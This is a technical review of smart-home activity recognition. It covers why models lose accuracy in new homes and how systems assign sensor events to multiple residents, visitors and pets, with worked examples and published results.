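In Aruba, DeepCASAS scored 88.62% when trained on the rest of the Aruba recording and 24.93% when trained on Milan. This 64-point drop is larger than the 59 points in Thukral and colleagues' table. Very little of it can come from overlapping windows, so it is strong evidence that most of the drop in Aruba is real.

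The results for Milan look strange by comparison, because DeepCASAS scored 44.49% there when trained on data from Aruba but only 15.69% when trained on Milan's own data. In Kyoto7, it also scored higher with Milan's training data (37.23%) than with Kyoto7's own (19.32%), although training on Aruba lowered the score to 14.12%.

Scoring by time probably has a lot to do with this. Someone who sleeps eight hours a night spends a third of the day asleep, but sleep accounts for only 401 of Aruba's 12,831 labelled stretches, or about 3%. Missing sleep therefore lowers a model's score much more when each minute counts equally than when each stretch does. *TRACE* names sleep and other long activities that set off few sensors as one of the main difficulties in Milan. A model trained on Aruba could beat the local one just by labelling more of the quiet hours as sleep.

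Macro F1 in Milan supports this reading. It was 7.69% for the model trained there and 10.52% for the model trained in Aruba, so neither recognized most activities. The higher accuracy also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 14 points.

It's still odd that a model would score only 15.69% in its own home. In Liu and colleagues' raw-stream test, DeepCASAS reached a macro F1 of 36.7% in Milan. The studies differ in their labels, window length and time-based scoring, and any of these could be responsible. Until someone explains the 15.69%, the Milan result is weak evidence about transfer in either direction, because a model has to work in its own home before it makes sense to measure how much accuracy it loses elsewhere.

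### Newer tests and more homes

Cook's test covered more datasets than the recent tests. *TRACE* transfers models among three CASAS homes, and Thukral and colleagues transfer them among four. *DomusFM* (2026) uses seven datasets, including two of van Kasteren's homes and the MuRAL recordings. Its model learns general patterns from unlabelled sensor events in six of the datasets and is then tested on the seventh.

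This leave-one-dataset-out test doesn't measure accuracy in a home without labels, because after the general training the researchers train the model further on 5% to 30% of the labelled training data from the left-out dataset. For Aruba, even 5% is about ten days' worth of labels. The researchers also pick these examples at random from the whole recording, whereas a new customer could at best label the first ten days.

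With 5% of the labels, the model's weighted F1 ranges from 0.38 in one of the two UCI homes to 0.89 in Orange4Home. On Milan, it scores 0.72 with 5% of the labels and 0.92 with 30%. These scores may be inflated because each 30-event window starts one event after the previous one. If the researchers shuffled the windows before splitting them into training and test sets, a typical test window would overlap with about two training windows with 5% of the labels and about fourteen with 30%.

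But leakage doesn't seem to help every model equally. DeepCASAS, trained on the same labelled examples but without the general training, improved only from 0.54 to 0.57 on Milan. The new model may be better at recognizing activities, or it may just be better at exploiting near-copies. Holding out whole days would show which.

*Thou Shalt Not Prompt* (2025) uses no training home and reports more than 60% accuracy on every dataset except Cairo and Kyoto7.

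More datasets would help because the number of homes limits how far any of these results generalize. *When 10,000 Windows Are Not 10,000 Tests* distinguishes between asking which model is better on the recorded data, on a future recording of the same people, and on a new person. For predicting performance in a new home, thousands of windows from Aruba count as one home. The twelve transfers in the DeepCASAS table aren't twelve independent tests either, since each home appears in six of them. The margins of error that Thukral and colleagues report, often below one point, measure how much the score varied when they divided the same data differently. They give almost no information about the score in a fifth home.

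Testing on unseen homes matters when choosing a model, as well as when reporting its final score. *Non-intrusive appliance state detection in unseen homes using classical machine learning* (2026) shows this for a related task, detecting which appliances are running. The weighted F1 was 0.548 when data from the same houses appeared in training and testing, and 0.447 on houses left out of training. The models that scored highest in the first test tended to drop the most in the second, so a researcher who chose a model by the first test could easily pick one that had learned the habits of particular households. The kettle was the easiest appliance to detect in the first test, but the fridge and the washing machine were easier to detect in unseen houses.

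Even a clean test on an unseen home doesn't show what caused the drop. *Floorplan-Context-Aware Cross-Environment Human Activity Recognition from mmWave Radar Point Clouds* (2026) tested a radar-based recognizer in a new environment, where it reached 66.97% accuracy. Adding floor-plan information raised this to 77.70%, still below the method's score in the original environment. The researchers caution that the furniture can't be the whole explanation, because the two datasets also differ in how they were recorded and in how common each activity is. The CASAS homes differ in even more ways. Going from Aruba to Kyoto7 changes the floor plan, the types of sensor, the number of residents and the mix of activities, and the 34.55% in the DeepCASAS table reflects all of these changes together.

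## Why a new floor plan, sensor set or resident breaks the model

A large part of the drop in accuracy occurs because the model identifies each sensor only by its name, and the next home uses the same names for different places. Between the Aruba and Milan homes, replacing sensor names with room names recovers a little under half of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss comes from differences in layout, habits and labelling, which are harder to correct. Most published tests change all of these at once.

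### What can differ between two homes

A recognizer learns from pairs, each consisting of an input $x$ (the features of a window) and an activity $a$. The probability of a pair in a given home splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,a) = P(a \mid x)\,P(x) = P(x \mid a)\,P(a)$$

Two homes can differ in any of these factors and also in the inputs themselves. Thukral and colleagues write this as $\chi_s \neq \chi_t$, meaning that the source and target homes have different sets of features. The features can differ even when the sensor names match. M007 is a motion detector in a bedroom in Aruba, but in Milan it is near a desk in a room used for work and television. Thukral and colleagues list the locations of some sensors in both homes, and of the thirteen names that appear on both lists, only M026 refers to a similar place. M013 is between the dining area and the living room in Aruba and by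 a bathroom sink in Milan, while T001 measures the temperature of a bedroom in one home and of the area near the stove in the other.

A missing sensor can also mislead the model. In the porridge example, the stove plug records no activity in 90% of medicine windows and 20% of cooking windows, so a classifier that counts inactivity as evidence multiplies the odds of medicine over cooking by 4.5. In a home with no stove plug, it does this in every window. The sensible fix is to leave the plug out of the calculation, but a count of zero looks the same whether the plug stayed off or was never installed.

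The second difference is in $P(x)$, how often each input occurs. Bouchabou and colleagues point out that sensors in a small flat tend to overlap, which makes the sequence of events noisier. Homes also produce events at very different rates. Liu and colleagues report that the median activity lasts 55 events in Milan and 270 in Kyoto7, which has two residents and a denser set of sensors. A window of 100 events is longer than a typical activity in Milan but covers little more than a third of one in Kyoto7. *TRACE* uses windows of 30 events in the CASAS homes, 40 in Orange4Home and 20 in the two UCI homes so that they cover roughly comparable lengths of time.

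A change in $P(x)$ alone can cause errors because the model hasn't learned the right answer for every input. It was trained on few examples of whatever was rare in the source home. If nobody there cooked after midnight, the model's answer for kitchen motion at 2 a.m. is little more than a guess.

The frequency of each activity, $P(a)$, also varies between homes. In Aruba, labelled stretches of relaxing are 1.8 times as common as those of meal preparation. In Milan, kitchen activity is 1.3 times as common as reading and watching television combined. When the evidence is ambiguous, a model trained in Aruba will predict relaxing too often in Milan.

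Finally, the same input can imply a different activity, which is a change in $P(a \mid x)$. Motion in Aruba's office usually suggests work. In Milan, the desk shares a room with the television, and the recording has 114 stretches of watching television and 54 at the desk, so motion in the "workspace" may well come from someone watching television. The floor plan causes this difference, but a resident's habits can have the same effect. If someone eats dinner on the sofa every night, sofa motion implies eating far more often than it did in the source home.

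These differences occur together. If one resident differs from another only in eating more often, $P(a)$ changes, but so do $P(x)$ and $P(a \mid x)$. There is more motion at the table, and that motion is more likely to mean a meal. $P(x \mid a)$, the distribution of sensor readings during a meal, stays the same, so a repair can rely on it.

*Machine Learning Techniques for Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition with Data Heterogeneity* (Ye, Sakurai et al., 2024) sorts the differences by origin instead: the type of sensor, change over time, the person, the spatial layout, or a mixture. As an example of a personal difference, it notes that some people make coffee in the morning and others in the evening. These categories are a natural way to describe homes, but they don't tell an engineer which repair to use, because one origin can alter several probabilities. If a model uses the time of day,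 an evening coffee drinker changes both the inputs it receives during coffee-making and the activity that kitchen motion at 8 p.m. implies.

### Two dinners in an unfamiliar home

A small naive Bayes model shows which errors each repair removes. The probabilities below are invented, but suppose they come from home A. Each room column gives the share of an activity's windows that contain motion in that room.

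| Activity | Frequency in A | Bedroom | Bathroom | Kitchen | Dining room | Living room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleeping | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Cooking | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Eating | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Relaxing | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The resident of home B fetches his dinner from the kitchen on both Monday and Tuesday, but eats at the dining table on Monday and on the sofa on Tuesday. The correct label is "eating" both times. As in the earlier example, the model multiplies each activity's frequency by its shares for the clues present.

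Raw sensor names cause errors because sensors 1, 2 and 3 are in the bedroom, bathroom and kitchen of home A, but in the dining room, kitchen and living room of home B. Monday's dinner sets off sensors 1 and 2, which the model treats as bedroom and bathroom. Sleeping scores 0.25 × 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.0675, relaxing scores 0.006, and eating scores 0.00005, so the model labels the dinner "sleeping" with a probability of 91%. Tuesday's dinner sets off sensors 2 and 3, which the model treats as bathroom and kitchen, so it labels the dinner "cooking", which scores slightly higher than relaxing.

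Using room names removes the absurd answers. Monday's clues become kitchen and dining room, so cooking scores 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.057 and eating scores 0.05 × 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.024. The model still wrongly picks cooking because cooking windows are six times as common as eating windows in home A. On Tuesday, relaxing has the highest score by a wide margin.

Now suppose that home B's frequencies are 0.30 for sleeping, 0.10 for cooking, 0.20 for eating and 0.40 for relaxing. The correction multiplies each activity's probability by the ratio of its frequencies in the two homes:

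$$P_B(a \mid x) \propto P_A(a \mid x)\,\frac{P_B(a)}{P_A(a)}$$

This works for any classifier that outputs reliable probabilities, as long as each activity triggers the sensors in the same way in both homes. The score for eating rises by a factor of four, and the score for cooking falls by a factor of three. On Monday, eating now scores 0.096 and cooking 0.019, so the model correctly labels the dinner as eating. On Tuesday, relaxing scores 0.076 and eating only 0.006.

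The recognizer still mislabels the sofa dinner because only 5% of eating windows in home A contain living-room motion. If the resident of home B eats on the sofa 70% of the time and at the table 30%, replacing A's shares with these gives eating a score of 0.20 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.084 on Tuesday, just above relaxing. Eating also still scores highest on Monday.

| Repair | Monday, at the table | Tuesday, on the sofa |
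|---|---|---|
| None (raw sensor names) | sleeping | cooking |
| Room names | cooking | relaxing |
| Room names and B's frequencies | **eating** | relaxing |
| All of these and B's eating places | **eating** | **eating** |

The repairs take more work further down the table. Anyone with a floor plan can supply the room names, and a short questionnaire might give rough frequencies. To learn where the resident eats, a researcher would need to ask them detailed questions or collect labelled examples of meals.

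Correcting the frequencies also creates new errors. If the resident cooks on Wednesday and walks through the dining room, that window contains the same two clues as Monday's dinner, so the corrected model labels it "eating". The model with room names alone would have been right. Some windows don't contain enough information to identify the activity. *TRACE* gives the example of a person sitting at a dining table, who might be eating, working or reading.

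### How much room names recover

Aruba and Milan are fairly close to a natural experiment because their layouts are similar but their residents are different. Thukral and colleagues ran the same kind of recurrent classifier on DeepCASAS's raw sensor names and on the simplest TDOST sentences. These sentences give each sensor's type, location and value, such as a motion sensor in the bedroom firing with value ON.

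| Accuracy | Trained on Aruba, tested on Milan | Trained on Milan, tested on Aruba |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor names | 50.5% | 37.4% |
| Sensor types and rooms | 67.6% | 63.8% |
| Sensor types and rooms, trained in the test home | 90.5% | 92.8% |

Judging by Thukral and colleagues' activity counts, a program that always answered "Other" would probably score about 58% in Milan and 51% in Aruba. The model with raw names therefore did worse than a program that ignored the sensors. Room descriptions recovered 17 of the 40 missing points in Milan and 26 of the 55 in Aruba.

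Some of the gain may come from the pretrained language model that encodes the sentences, rather than from knowing the rooms. The model can place "office" close to "workspace" even though no home uses both names. Giving the classifier room names as plain integers would show how much this encoding helps. Cook's 2010 models had plain room labels and still lost about 28 points on average on left-out datasets, so room names don't solve the whole problem.

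They don't always help. Accuracy fell in four of the twelve transfers among the CASAS homes, all involving Cairo or Kyoto7. Some of these drops may be harmless. From Cairo to Milan, accuracy fell by almost 9 points but weighted F1 stayed at 64%, which could happen if the model predicted "Other" less often. From Cairo to Kyoto7, where "Other" dominates the training data, Thukral and colleagues also blame very different sensors and the different behaviours that "Other" covers in each home.

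Even with the room descriptions, a gap of 23 points remains in Milan and 29 in Aruba. Besides having different residents, the homes differ in how their rooms connect, where the detectors hang within each room and what the annotators called an activity, so the residents can't be assumed to explain the whole gap.

### Moving the sensors but not the resident

Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of sensor position. LastAct's floor plan is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, with a dot for each event. They trained the model with the dots in the correct positions, then shifted them at random during testing only. The home, resident and recorded events stayed the same.

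The largest shift had a variance of 3, so a dot typically moved about 1.7 cells in each direction, or 5% of the grid's width. The table shows macro F1 before and after.

| Home | Windows within one activity | Windows spanning activities |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | 68.9% → 68.2% | 52.1% → 44.7% |
| Aruba | 72.6% → 72.4% | 55.8% → 49.5% |
| Kyoto7 | 59.2% → 55.1% | 55.8% → 52.1% |
| Orange | 63.8% → 51.6% | 61.2% → 46.9% |

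In Milan and Aruba, small position errors hardly matter while the resident keeps to one activity. They matter more when the model has to find where one activity ends and the next begins, probably because a shifted dot can look like a move to another part of the room. The errors do the most harm in Orange, where the floor plan was already approximate. Liu and colleagues had to construct it because the recording supplies only room-level descriptions.

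This measures the effect of a wrong map, which isn't quite the same as the effect of moving a sensor, because a detector that has really moved fires at different times. Bouchabou and colleagues describe a detector mounted above a bed to record when the resident is using the bed. If she moves the bed across the room, the detector misses her, and correcting the map won't recover the missing events.

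The shifts are also far smaller than the differences between floor plans, where the kitchen may be at the opposite end of the home. Liu and colleagues say that if sensors move to different rooms, the map needs updating and the model needs recalibrating or further training. They also say their tests don't establish that LastAct works across homes. A model such as DeepCASAS, which doesn't use positions, would lose no accuracy in this test even though it fails badly in a new home.

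### Changing the resident but not the home

An experiment to isolate the effect of a new resident would keep the flat and its sensors the same and change only the tenant. Cook's Kyoto recordings don't provide this test, because more than the residents can change between recordings.

Researchers can test each kind of change separately much more easily with wearable sensors than with smart homes. *BenchHAR* (2026) does this by grouping recordings by person, sensor position on the body and device. A researcher can give the same watch to twenty people in an afternoon, but it takes years for twenty people to live in the same flat in turn, each long enough to form habits.

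Smart-home tests therefore tend to change the home, sensors and residents together. When *DomusFM* leaves a dataset out of training, both the home and the residents are new to the model. *TRACE* attributes the large performance drops of its baseline models to layouts, sensor configurations, activity distributions and routines, but does not estimate how much each contributes. Bouchabou and colleagues note that the CASAS volunteers are mainly elderly, whereas Orange4Home covers a young resident in a flat with 236 sensors. If a model trained on one fails on the other, the cause could be the resident's age, the sensors or the rooms.

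A cleaner test would have two tenants swap flats, with the same annotator labelling all four recordings. Researchers could train a model on the first tenant in the first flat, then test it on the second tenant in that flat and on the first tenant in the other flat. Even this wouldn't neatly split the drop in accuracy between person and flat, because habits depend on the home. Someone who eats on the sofa in a flat with no dining table may sit at the table in a flat that has one. The part of the drop caused by such changes results from the combination of person and flat, so assigning it to either one would be arbitrary.

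### When the labels mean different things

The last difference is in how annotators labeled activities. Bouchabou and colleagues report that every dataset has its own list of labels. To compare homes, Thukral and colleagues translated these lists into twelve shared labels, such as "cook", "work" and "bathing". Most of the translations are sensible, but some are odd.

In Aruba, washing dishes, housekeeping and time in the office are all relabelled "work", and the two chores make up 98 of the 269 stretches with that label. In Milan, everything under "kitchen activity" is relabelled "cook". Washing up at the kitchen sink is therefore "work" in Aruba and, if the annotator counted it as kitchen activity, "cook" in Milan. A model that had learned Aruba's labels perfectly would then mislabel washing up in Milan. Better sensors, even a camera, couldn't fix this, because the model would already have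 identified the behaviour correctly.

The bathroom labels have a similar problem. Milan's "guest bathroom" and "master bathroom" both become "bathing", although people do other things in a bathroom. Kyoto7's "personal hygiene" stays a separate label, so a test between the two homes includes neither "bathing" nor "personal hygiene".

The activity label "Guest bathroom" is also the name of a room, so a model can score well on it by reporting where the motion was. *A Reproducible Benchmark-Validity Audit and Calibration Study for Cross-Home Fault Diagnosis* describes a similar risk in detecting faulty sensors when labels come from a simple rule. A model can then score well by reproducing the rule, so a high score isn't evidence that it has learned something it can use elsewhere.

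Letting software choose the activities doesn't produce a common list either. *OrganicHAR* (2026) describes a system that discovers recurring activities in each home with the help of video analysis. It identified "waste disposal" as a separate activity in only one home. In another, it distinguished interactions with the refrigerator door from general use of the refrigerator. Both distinctions are reasonable, but a model trained on one home's list would have no correct label for some activities on another's.

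Bouchabou and colleagues suggest a hierarchy of labels, in which cooking lunch and cooking dinner both come under cooking. This would help when two annotators agreed about the activity but recorded it in different detail. But broad labels are less useful, because a nurse can't tell from "kitchen activity" whether someone has eaten. A hierarchy also doesn't settle whether washing up belongs with cooking or with housework. Someone has to choose one definition and relabel the recordings, which is difficult when motion events are the only record of what happened.

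A difference in labelling can look like a difference in habits. Aruba has one labelled stretch of eating for every six of meal preparation. Milan has one stretch of "dining room activity", which Thukral and colleagues treat as eating, for every 25 of kitchen activity. The Milan resident may have eaten many of her meals in the kitchen or in front of the television, or the annotator may have used the label only for meals in the dining room. A model trained in Aruba needs to learn a new habit if the resident often ate outside the dining room, but if the annotator used a narrower label, the model could recognize every meal correctly and still be marked wrong on some of them.

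## Several residents, visitors and pets

In the worked examples so far, one person was at home and caused every event in the window. When two people are at home, their events arrive in a single stream, and most ambient sensors don't record who triggered them. Working out which resident triggered each event is called *data association*. In homes they were trained in, the best recent systems get 76% to 82% of events right over short stretches, and do worse over longer ones. Visitors and pets cause the same problem in homes that researchers count as single-resident, but there is much less evidence on how often systems get those cases wrong.

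### Ten events with two valid readings

The table shows an invented sensor stream from a home where every room opens onto the hall. It leaves out the motion detectors' OFF messages. Nora starts in the bedroom and Tom in the living room.

| No. | Time | Sensor | Change | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:10:02 | bedroom motion | ON | Nora | Nora |
| 2 | 08:10:05 | living-room motion | ON | Tom | Tom |
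| 3 | 08:10:12 | hall motion | ON | both | both |
| 4 | 08:10:20 | kitchen motion | ON | Nora | Tom |
| 5 | 08:10:21 | bathroom motion | ON | Tom | Nora |
| 6 | 08:10:34 | fridge door | OPEN | Nora | Tom |
| 7 | 08:10:39 | medicine cabinet | OPEN | Tom | Nora |
| 8 | 08:10:41 | fridge door | CLOSE | Nora | Tom |
| 9 | 08:10:48 | medicine cabinet | CLOSE | Tom | Nora |
| 10 | 08:10:55 | stove plug | ON | Nora | Tom |

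Both interpretations fit the floor plan and the timing. In the first, Nora makes breakfast while Tom takes a pill. In the second, Tom makes breakfast while Nora takes a pill. If the pills are Nora's, a nurse needs to know which interpretation is right, but these ten events give no evidence for one over the other.

A recognizer built for one person treats the last six events as one person's behaviour. Those events include the stove plug and the medicine cabinet, so the naive Bayes model from the porridge example would again choose cooking by about four to one and miss the pill. Even if the model could return two labels, as it would need to for one person doing two things at once, it still wouldn't show who took the pill. *The Problem of Monitoring Activities of Older People in Multi-Resident Scenarios* similarly notes that motion in two rooms at once reveals that two people are present, but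 not which person is in which room.

The number of possible assignments grows quickly. Each event can belong to Nora, Tom or both, so ten events allow $3^{10}$, or 59,049, assignments. With $K$ residents and $n$ events, the number is

$$(2^K - 1)^n$$

Four residents and ten events give about 577 billion. The floor plan rules out most of these, but it often leaves more than one.

### Classifying each event alone

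The simplest method assigns each event to a person without considering the events around it. Crandall and Cook, in *Attributing Events to Individuals in Multi-Inhabitant Environments*, used naive Bayes to do this for three people in a university lab. Given only the sensor and its message, the classifier correctly assigned 31% of the events from a participant they call Charlie. Another participant had produced about 62% of the training events, so the classifier tended to assign ambiguous events to him. When it was also given the hour of the day, it correctly assigned 87% of Charlie's events and more than 93% of events overall. Keeping only the events where someone stayed in one place for a while raised the overall figure to 98%.

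These scores are much less impressive than they look, because Crandall and Cook used only the periods when one person was in the lab, so the classifier never had to separate two people's events. They also chose the test events at random from the same three weeks as the training events. The large gain from using the hour of the day suggests that the classifier mostly learned when each person was usually there. One participant was the only person who ever arrived before 10 a.m., and another often stayed late. Schedules like these wouldn't help distinguish a couple who have breakfast together, and a schedule learned in one household wouldn't apply to another.

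Classifying each event separately can also produce impossible results. If Tom usually gets up first, the classifier may assign him both the kitchen motion at 08:10:20 and the bathroom motion one second later.

### Hidden Markov models and conditional random fields

A hidden Markov model can avoid some of these contradictions by making each assignment depend on the previous one. But in some versions, the hidden state describes only the person who triggered the latest event. Suppose Nora lies still in the bath for twenty minutes while Tom triggers fifty events in the kitchen. The state no longer includes Nora's location, so the model may assign the next bathroom event to Tom. Chen and colleagues consider this loss of "silent" residents the main flaw of such methods, and also find it in some recent neural networks.

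Another option is to predict what both residents are doing without first assigning each sensor event to one of them. *On Multi-resident Activity Recognition in Ambient Smart-Homes* (Tran, Zhang and Karunanithi, 2018) treats each pair of activities as one label, such as "Nora cooking, Tom taking medicine". It compares an HMM, a CRF and a recurrent network with gated recurrent units, a simpler alternative to the LSTM. The table shows how often each model labelled both residents' activities correctly.

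| Model | CASAS, two residents | ARAS House A | ARAS House B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMM | 56.58% | 19.13% | 75.07% |
| CRF | 64.32% | 61.72% | 76.23% |
| Recurrent network | 83.66% | 56.23% | 76.83% |

On average, models that predicted the two residents' activities as a pair did better than models that predicted each resident's activity separately, even when Tran and colleagues scored one resident at a time. That makes sense, because what one person does at dinner time depends on what the other is doing. But 15 activities per person give 225 possible pairs, and the 27 activities in ARAS give 729. A model has no examples to learn from for pairs missing from its training data, and its labels don't cover a third person.

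All of these are within-home tests, and the 83.66% comes from a single test day. The residents in the CASAS recording also worked through 15 set tasks, each assigned to a particular resident. A sequence model can learn that script, which wouldn't exist in an ordinary home.

Both approaches need labelled data from people living together. *A Two-stage Method for Solving Multi-resident Activity Recognition in Smart Environments* describes how Singla and colleagues moved from one HMM for everybody to one HMM per resident. They first had to assign each event to a resident by hand, and events in a live system don't come with those assignments.

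### Tracking everyone at once

Wilson and Atkeson's 2005 method keeps a location and an activity for every resident, including those who aren't triggering any sensors:

$$S_t = \{s_t^1, s_t^2, \dots, s_t^K\}$$

The method uses a *particle filter*, which keeps many guesses, called particles, about who triggered each event so far. When a new event arrives, the filter assigns it to a resident in each particle, and that resident's HMM gives the probability of the move. The filter then drops unlikely particles and copies likely ones. In the example, about half the particles might have Nora in the kitchen after event 4 and the other half Tom. If the person in the bathroom later lay down on Nora's side of the bed, most particles with Tom in the bathroom would disappear, which would also settle who took the pill.

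This design has an advantage for new homes, because the separate HMMs can learn movement patterns from recordings of one person living alone. But the original version must be given the number of residents in advance. The number of plausible histories also grows so fast that, according to Chen and colleagues, the filter would need an impractical number of particles in larger households.

### sMRT

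Wang and Cook (2020), in *Towards Unsupervised Multi-Resident Tracking in Ambient Assisted Living*, tried to do without labels, a floor plan and a fixed number of residents. Their method, sMRT, first gives each sensor a position in an abstract space. Sensors that often fire within a few events of each other get similar positions, so the hall detector should end up near the kitchen detector. If $z_i$ is the position of sensor $i$, the model learns positions that make the observed pairs likely under

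$$P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_j)}{\sum_k \exp(z_i \cdot z_k)}$$

The method then treats each resident as a point moving through this space at constant velocity. At each step, a filter predicts where the points have gone and uses the active sensors to correct the prediction. The filter represents possible positions as a set of weighted bell curves, and the weights add up to the expected number of people. For example, weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 give an expected count of two. Finally, the method assigns each active sensor to the resident most likely to have triggered it.

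The filter assumes that people move through a home at constant velocity. Wang and Cook call this a strong assumption, and people don't actually move that way. The filter has the most trouble with quiet periods. If someone sits still for half an hour, uncertainty about their position grows until the filter drops them, and when they get up, the filter may count them as a new person.

The test home was a two-bedroom flat with 25 motion detectors. An older couple lived there, one of whom had Parkinson's disease, and their son and a friend sometimes stayed. In one extract, from Christmas afternoon in 2016, three people triggered seventeen detector messages in sixteen seconds, including three that two people triggered at once.

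Over nine days, sMRT assigned 80% of events correctly, but this figure overstates how well it followed people. It produced 2,834 separate tracks for four people, or about 18 events per track. Wang and Cook used the correct answers to match each track to the person who had caused most of its events, so a tracker can score well even if it keeps losing people and starting new tracks. Their stricter score, which also counts lost, duplicated and switched tracks as errors, was 0.47.

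A much simpler tracker also assigned 80% of events correctly and got 0.69 on the stricter score. It assigns each event to whoever was last seen at a neighbouring sensor, using the floor plan to decide which sensors are neighbours. The comparison isn't quite fair, because this tracker learned its movement probabilities from labels in the same recording. Still, the result suggests a floor plan is worth asking for.

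The labels are also less certain than labels made from video would be. Annotators assigned the events by looking at the sensor data on a floor plan, so in a case like Nora and Tom's, the "correct" answer would be a guess.

### Learning to assign events from examples

Chen and colleagues treat assigning events to people as a sequence of decisions. For each new event, their model receives that event and the most recent ones assigned to each person. It then assigns the new event to one or more known residents or to a new person. That assignment becomes part of the history used for the next event.

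They describe this as a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical framework for sequences of choices in which each choice affects the next situation. In principle, the model receives a reward of 1 when it names exactly the right people and 0 otherwise, but they train it by *behaviour cloning*, which means it learns to copy the assignments in labelled recordings. The result is a classifier that runs repeatedly on its own earlier answers.

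One version is a small transformer, a neural network that can relate any event in its input to any other. Another is Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, further trained on the same task. Its instructions describe the home's layout, what each sensor is attached to, and rules such as that a person can't sit in two places at once. LAHAR, an earlier language-model tracker, uses GPT-4o to keep a written summary of what each resident is doing, with no training on sensor data.

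The team tested these methods on three recordings. CASAS ADLMR has 26 sessions, each with a different pair of people performing the 15 set tasks. MARBLE has 76 short scripted sessions, and MuRAL is unscripted. The table gives the share of events assigned correctly.

| Method | CASAS ADLMR | MARBLE | MuRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every event to one person | 0.580 | 0.729 | 0.551 |
| sMRT | 0.561 | 0.119 | 0.529 |
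| LAHAR | not tested | 0.730 | 0.616 |
| Transformer | 0.757 | 0.792 | 0.728 |
| Trained language model | not tested | 0.824 | 0.773 |

Assigning every event to one person scores 0.729 on MARBLE because many of its sessions have only one person. LAHAR scores 0.730, which is no real improvement, though it estimates the number of people more accurately. The new models beat the one-person baseline on all three datasets, by 18 points on CASAS, 10 on MARBLE and 22 on MuRAL.

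sMRT probably scored very low on MARBLE because the method doesn't suit that recording. The 76 sessions average 26 events each, only about 2,000 in total, and the sensors are mats, contacts and plugs instead of the motion detectors that sMRT was designed for. sMRT's estimate of the number of people was wrong by 15 on average.

Tracking where everyone is seems to matter more than a long history of events. On MuRAL, the settings that worked best in tuning gave the model only the most recent event for each resident.

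### Mistakes that last

Chen and colleagues score the model on windows of 16 events and rename the people in each window in order of first appearance, so one early mistake doesn't lower the score for the whole session. This is reasonable for measuring short-term tracking, but if the model swaps two people and never swaps them back, every window after the swap can still score 100%, even though the nurse would find Nora's pills in Tom's record from then on.

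More of these swaps show up in longer windows. The transformer's accuracy on MuRAL falls from 0.908 on very short windows to 0.457 on windows of 128 events.

In one MuRAL session, a language model confused two residents. One of them put a bag on the couch and went to the bathroom. The couch sensor didn't send OFF until its delay had run out, one second before the bathroom detector sent ON. The model assigned the bathroom event to the other resident, probably because it treated one second as too short for the walk. It then assigned most of the pair's later events to the wrong person, although it correctly followed a third person who arrived afterwards. A system that has learned one sensor's delay could make the same mistake in a home with different hardware.

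Postponing the decision helps somewhat. In one CASAS session, the transformer gave the first event a probability of 0.865 of involving resident A and 0.507 of involving resident B. It scored the two main options as follows:

$$\text{both: } 0.865 \times 0.507 \approx 0.44 \qquad \text{A alone: } 0.865 \times 0.493 \approx 0.43$$

Normally the method would select "both" and base later assignments on that mistake. With *beam search*, which keeps several possible histories, the decision could be delayed until the fifth event, from a distant sensor, showed that B had been elsewhere. On CASAS, beam search raised the average run of correct assignments from 6.2 to 6.8 events but barely changed accuracy.

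Events that two people cause together remain difficult. They make up 14.4% of CASAS events and 8.5% of MuRAL events, and the models identified the right number of people in only 35% and about 41% of them, respectively. Most often, the models assigned a shared event to one person.

Tracking a person's movements perfectly doesn't reveal which resident they are. *Pervasive Computing Technologies to Continuously Assess Alzheimer's Disease Progression and Intervention Efficacy* describes a method that distinguishes residents by walking speed, provided that their speeds in clinical tests differ by at least 15 cm per second. This could work for some couples, but if illness slows the faster walker, the method could start confusing the two when their records matter most.

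### Using a tracker in another home

Chen and colleagues also trained the language model on one recording and tested it on another, changing only the written description of the home. On MuRAL, the model scored 0.460 without such training, 0.695 after training on MARBLE, and 0.773 after training on MuRAL itself. The MARBLE-trained model's improvement over assigning every event to one person was about two-thirds as large as the MuRAL-trained model's.

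The higher score in the other direction, 0.765, does not reflect better tracking. The model assigned most events to a single resident, which scores well on MARBLE whether or not a model has learned anything about tracking. Its estimate of the number of people was therefore nearly as poor as the one-person baseline's.

The team calls this evidence preliminary. The result on MuRAL is encouraging because the model had no labelled events from that flat, and a rule such as "nobody can be in two rooms at once" should apply in any home. But both recordings come from laboratories with sensors on individual seats, and MARBLE has eight pressure mats in its seating areas alone. Chen and colleagues say such layouts are extremely rare in ordinary households. Only about four of MuRAL's 21 sessions are left for testing.

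### Health monitoring in shared homes

Many health studies have avoided the problem by including only people who live alone. Aramendi and colleagues, who predicted functional decline from activity records, discarded all their data from two-person homes, according to Chen and colleagues. Giannios and colleagues limited their method for detecting cognitive impairment to people living alone. Chan and colleagues reviewed 46 studies and found no clinical study that had validated ambient sensors in realistic shared homes. Some recent general-purpose models, such as DomusFM, also assume one occupant.

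To find out how better tracking would affect such measures, Chen and colleagues calculated how long each resident spent on each task in eight CASAS sessions. They assumed perfect activity recognition, so all the errors came from assigning events to the wrong person. Total times for the first five tasks were within 7% of the true values. Times for most later tasks were 11% to 48% too short, and one resident's share of a joint task was 157% too long. In one session, the system assigned a resident no time for a 340-second task during dinner preparation.

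An error like that could easily look like a clinical change. It could also hide a real one, for example if the system assigns Tom's cooking to Nora after she has stopped cooking.

### Visitors

Benmansour, Bouchachia and Feham (2015) point out that people who live alone still have visits from relatives and professional carers. A carer who cooks lunch every day is a particular problem for health monitoring, because a recognizer that assumes one occupant will attribute the cooking to the resident. Her record may therefore look healthier as she needs more help.

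*Online Guest Detection in a Smart Home using Pervasive Sensors* (Renoux, Köckemann and Loutfi, 2020) first estimates how many people could explain the current sensor activity, given the sensor layout. If the kitchen and bathroom detectors fire at the same moment and cover no common area, at least two people must be present. The paper reports accurate estimates in two homes, using real and simulated data. This kind of reasoning can miss a guest who sits with the resident in the living room, because the guest may not trigger any sensor that the resident couldn't have triggered alone.

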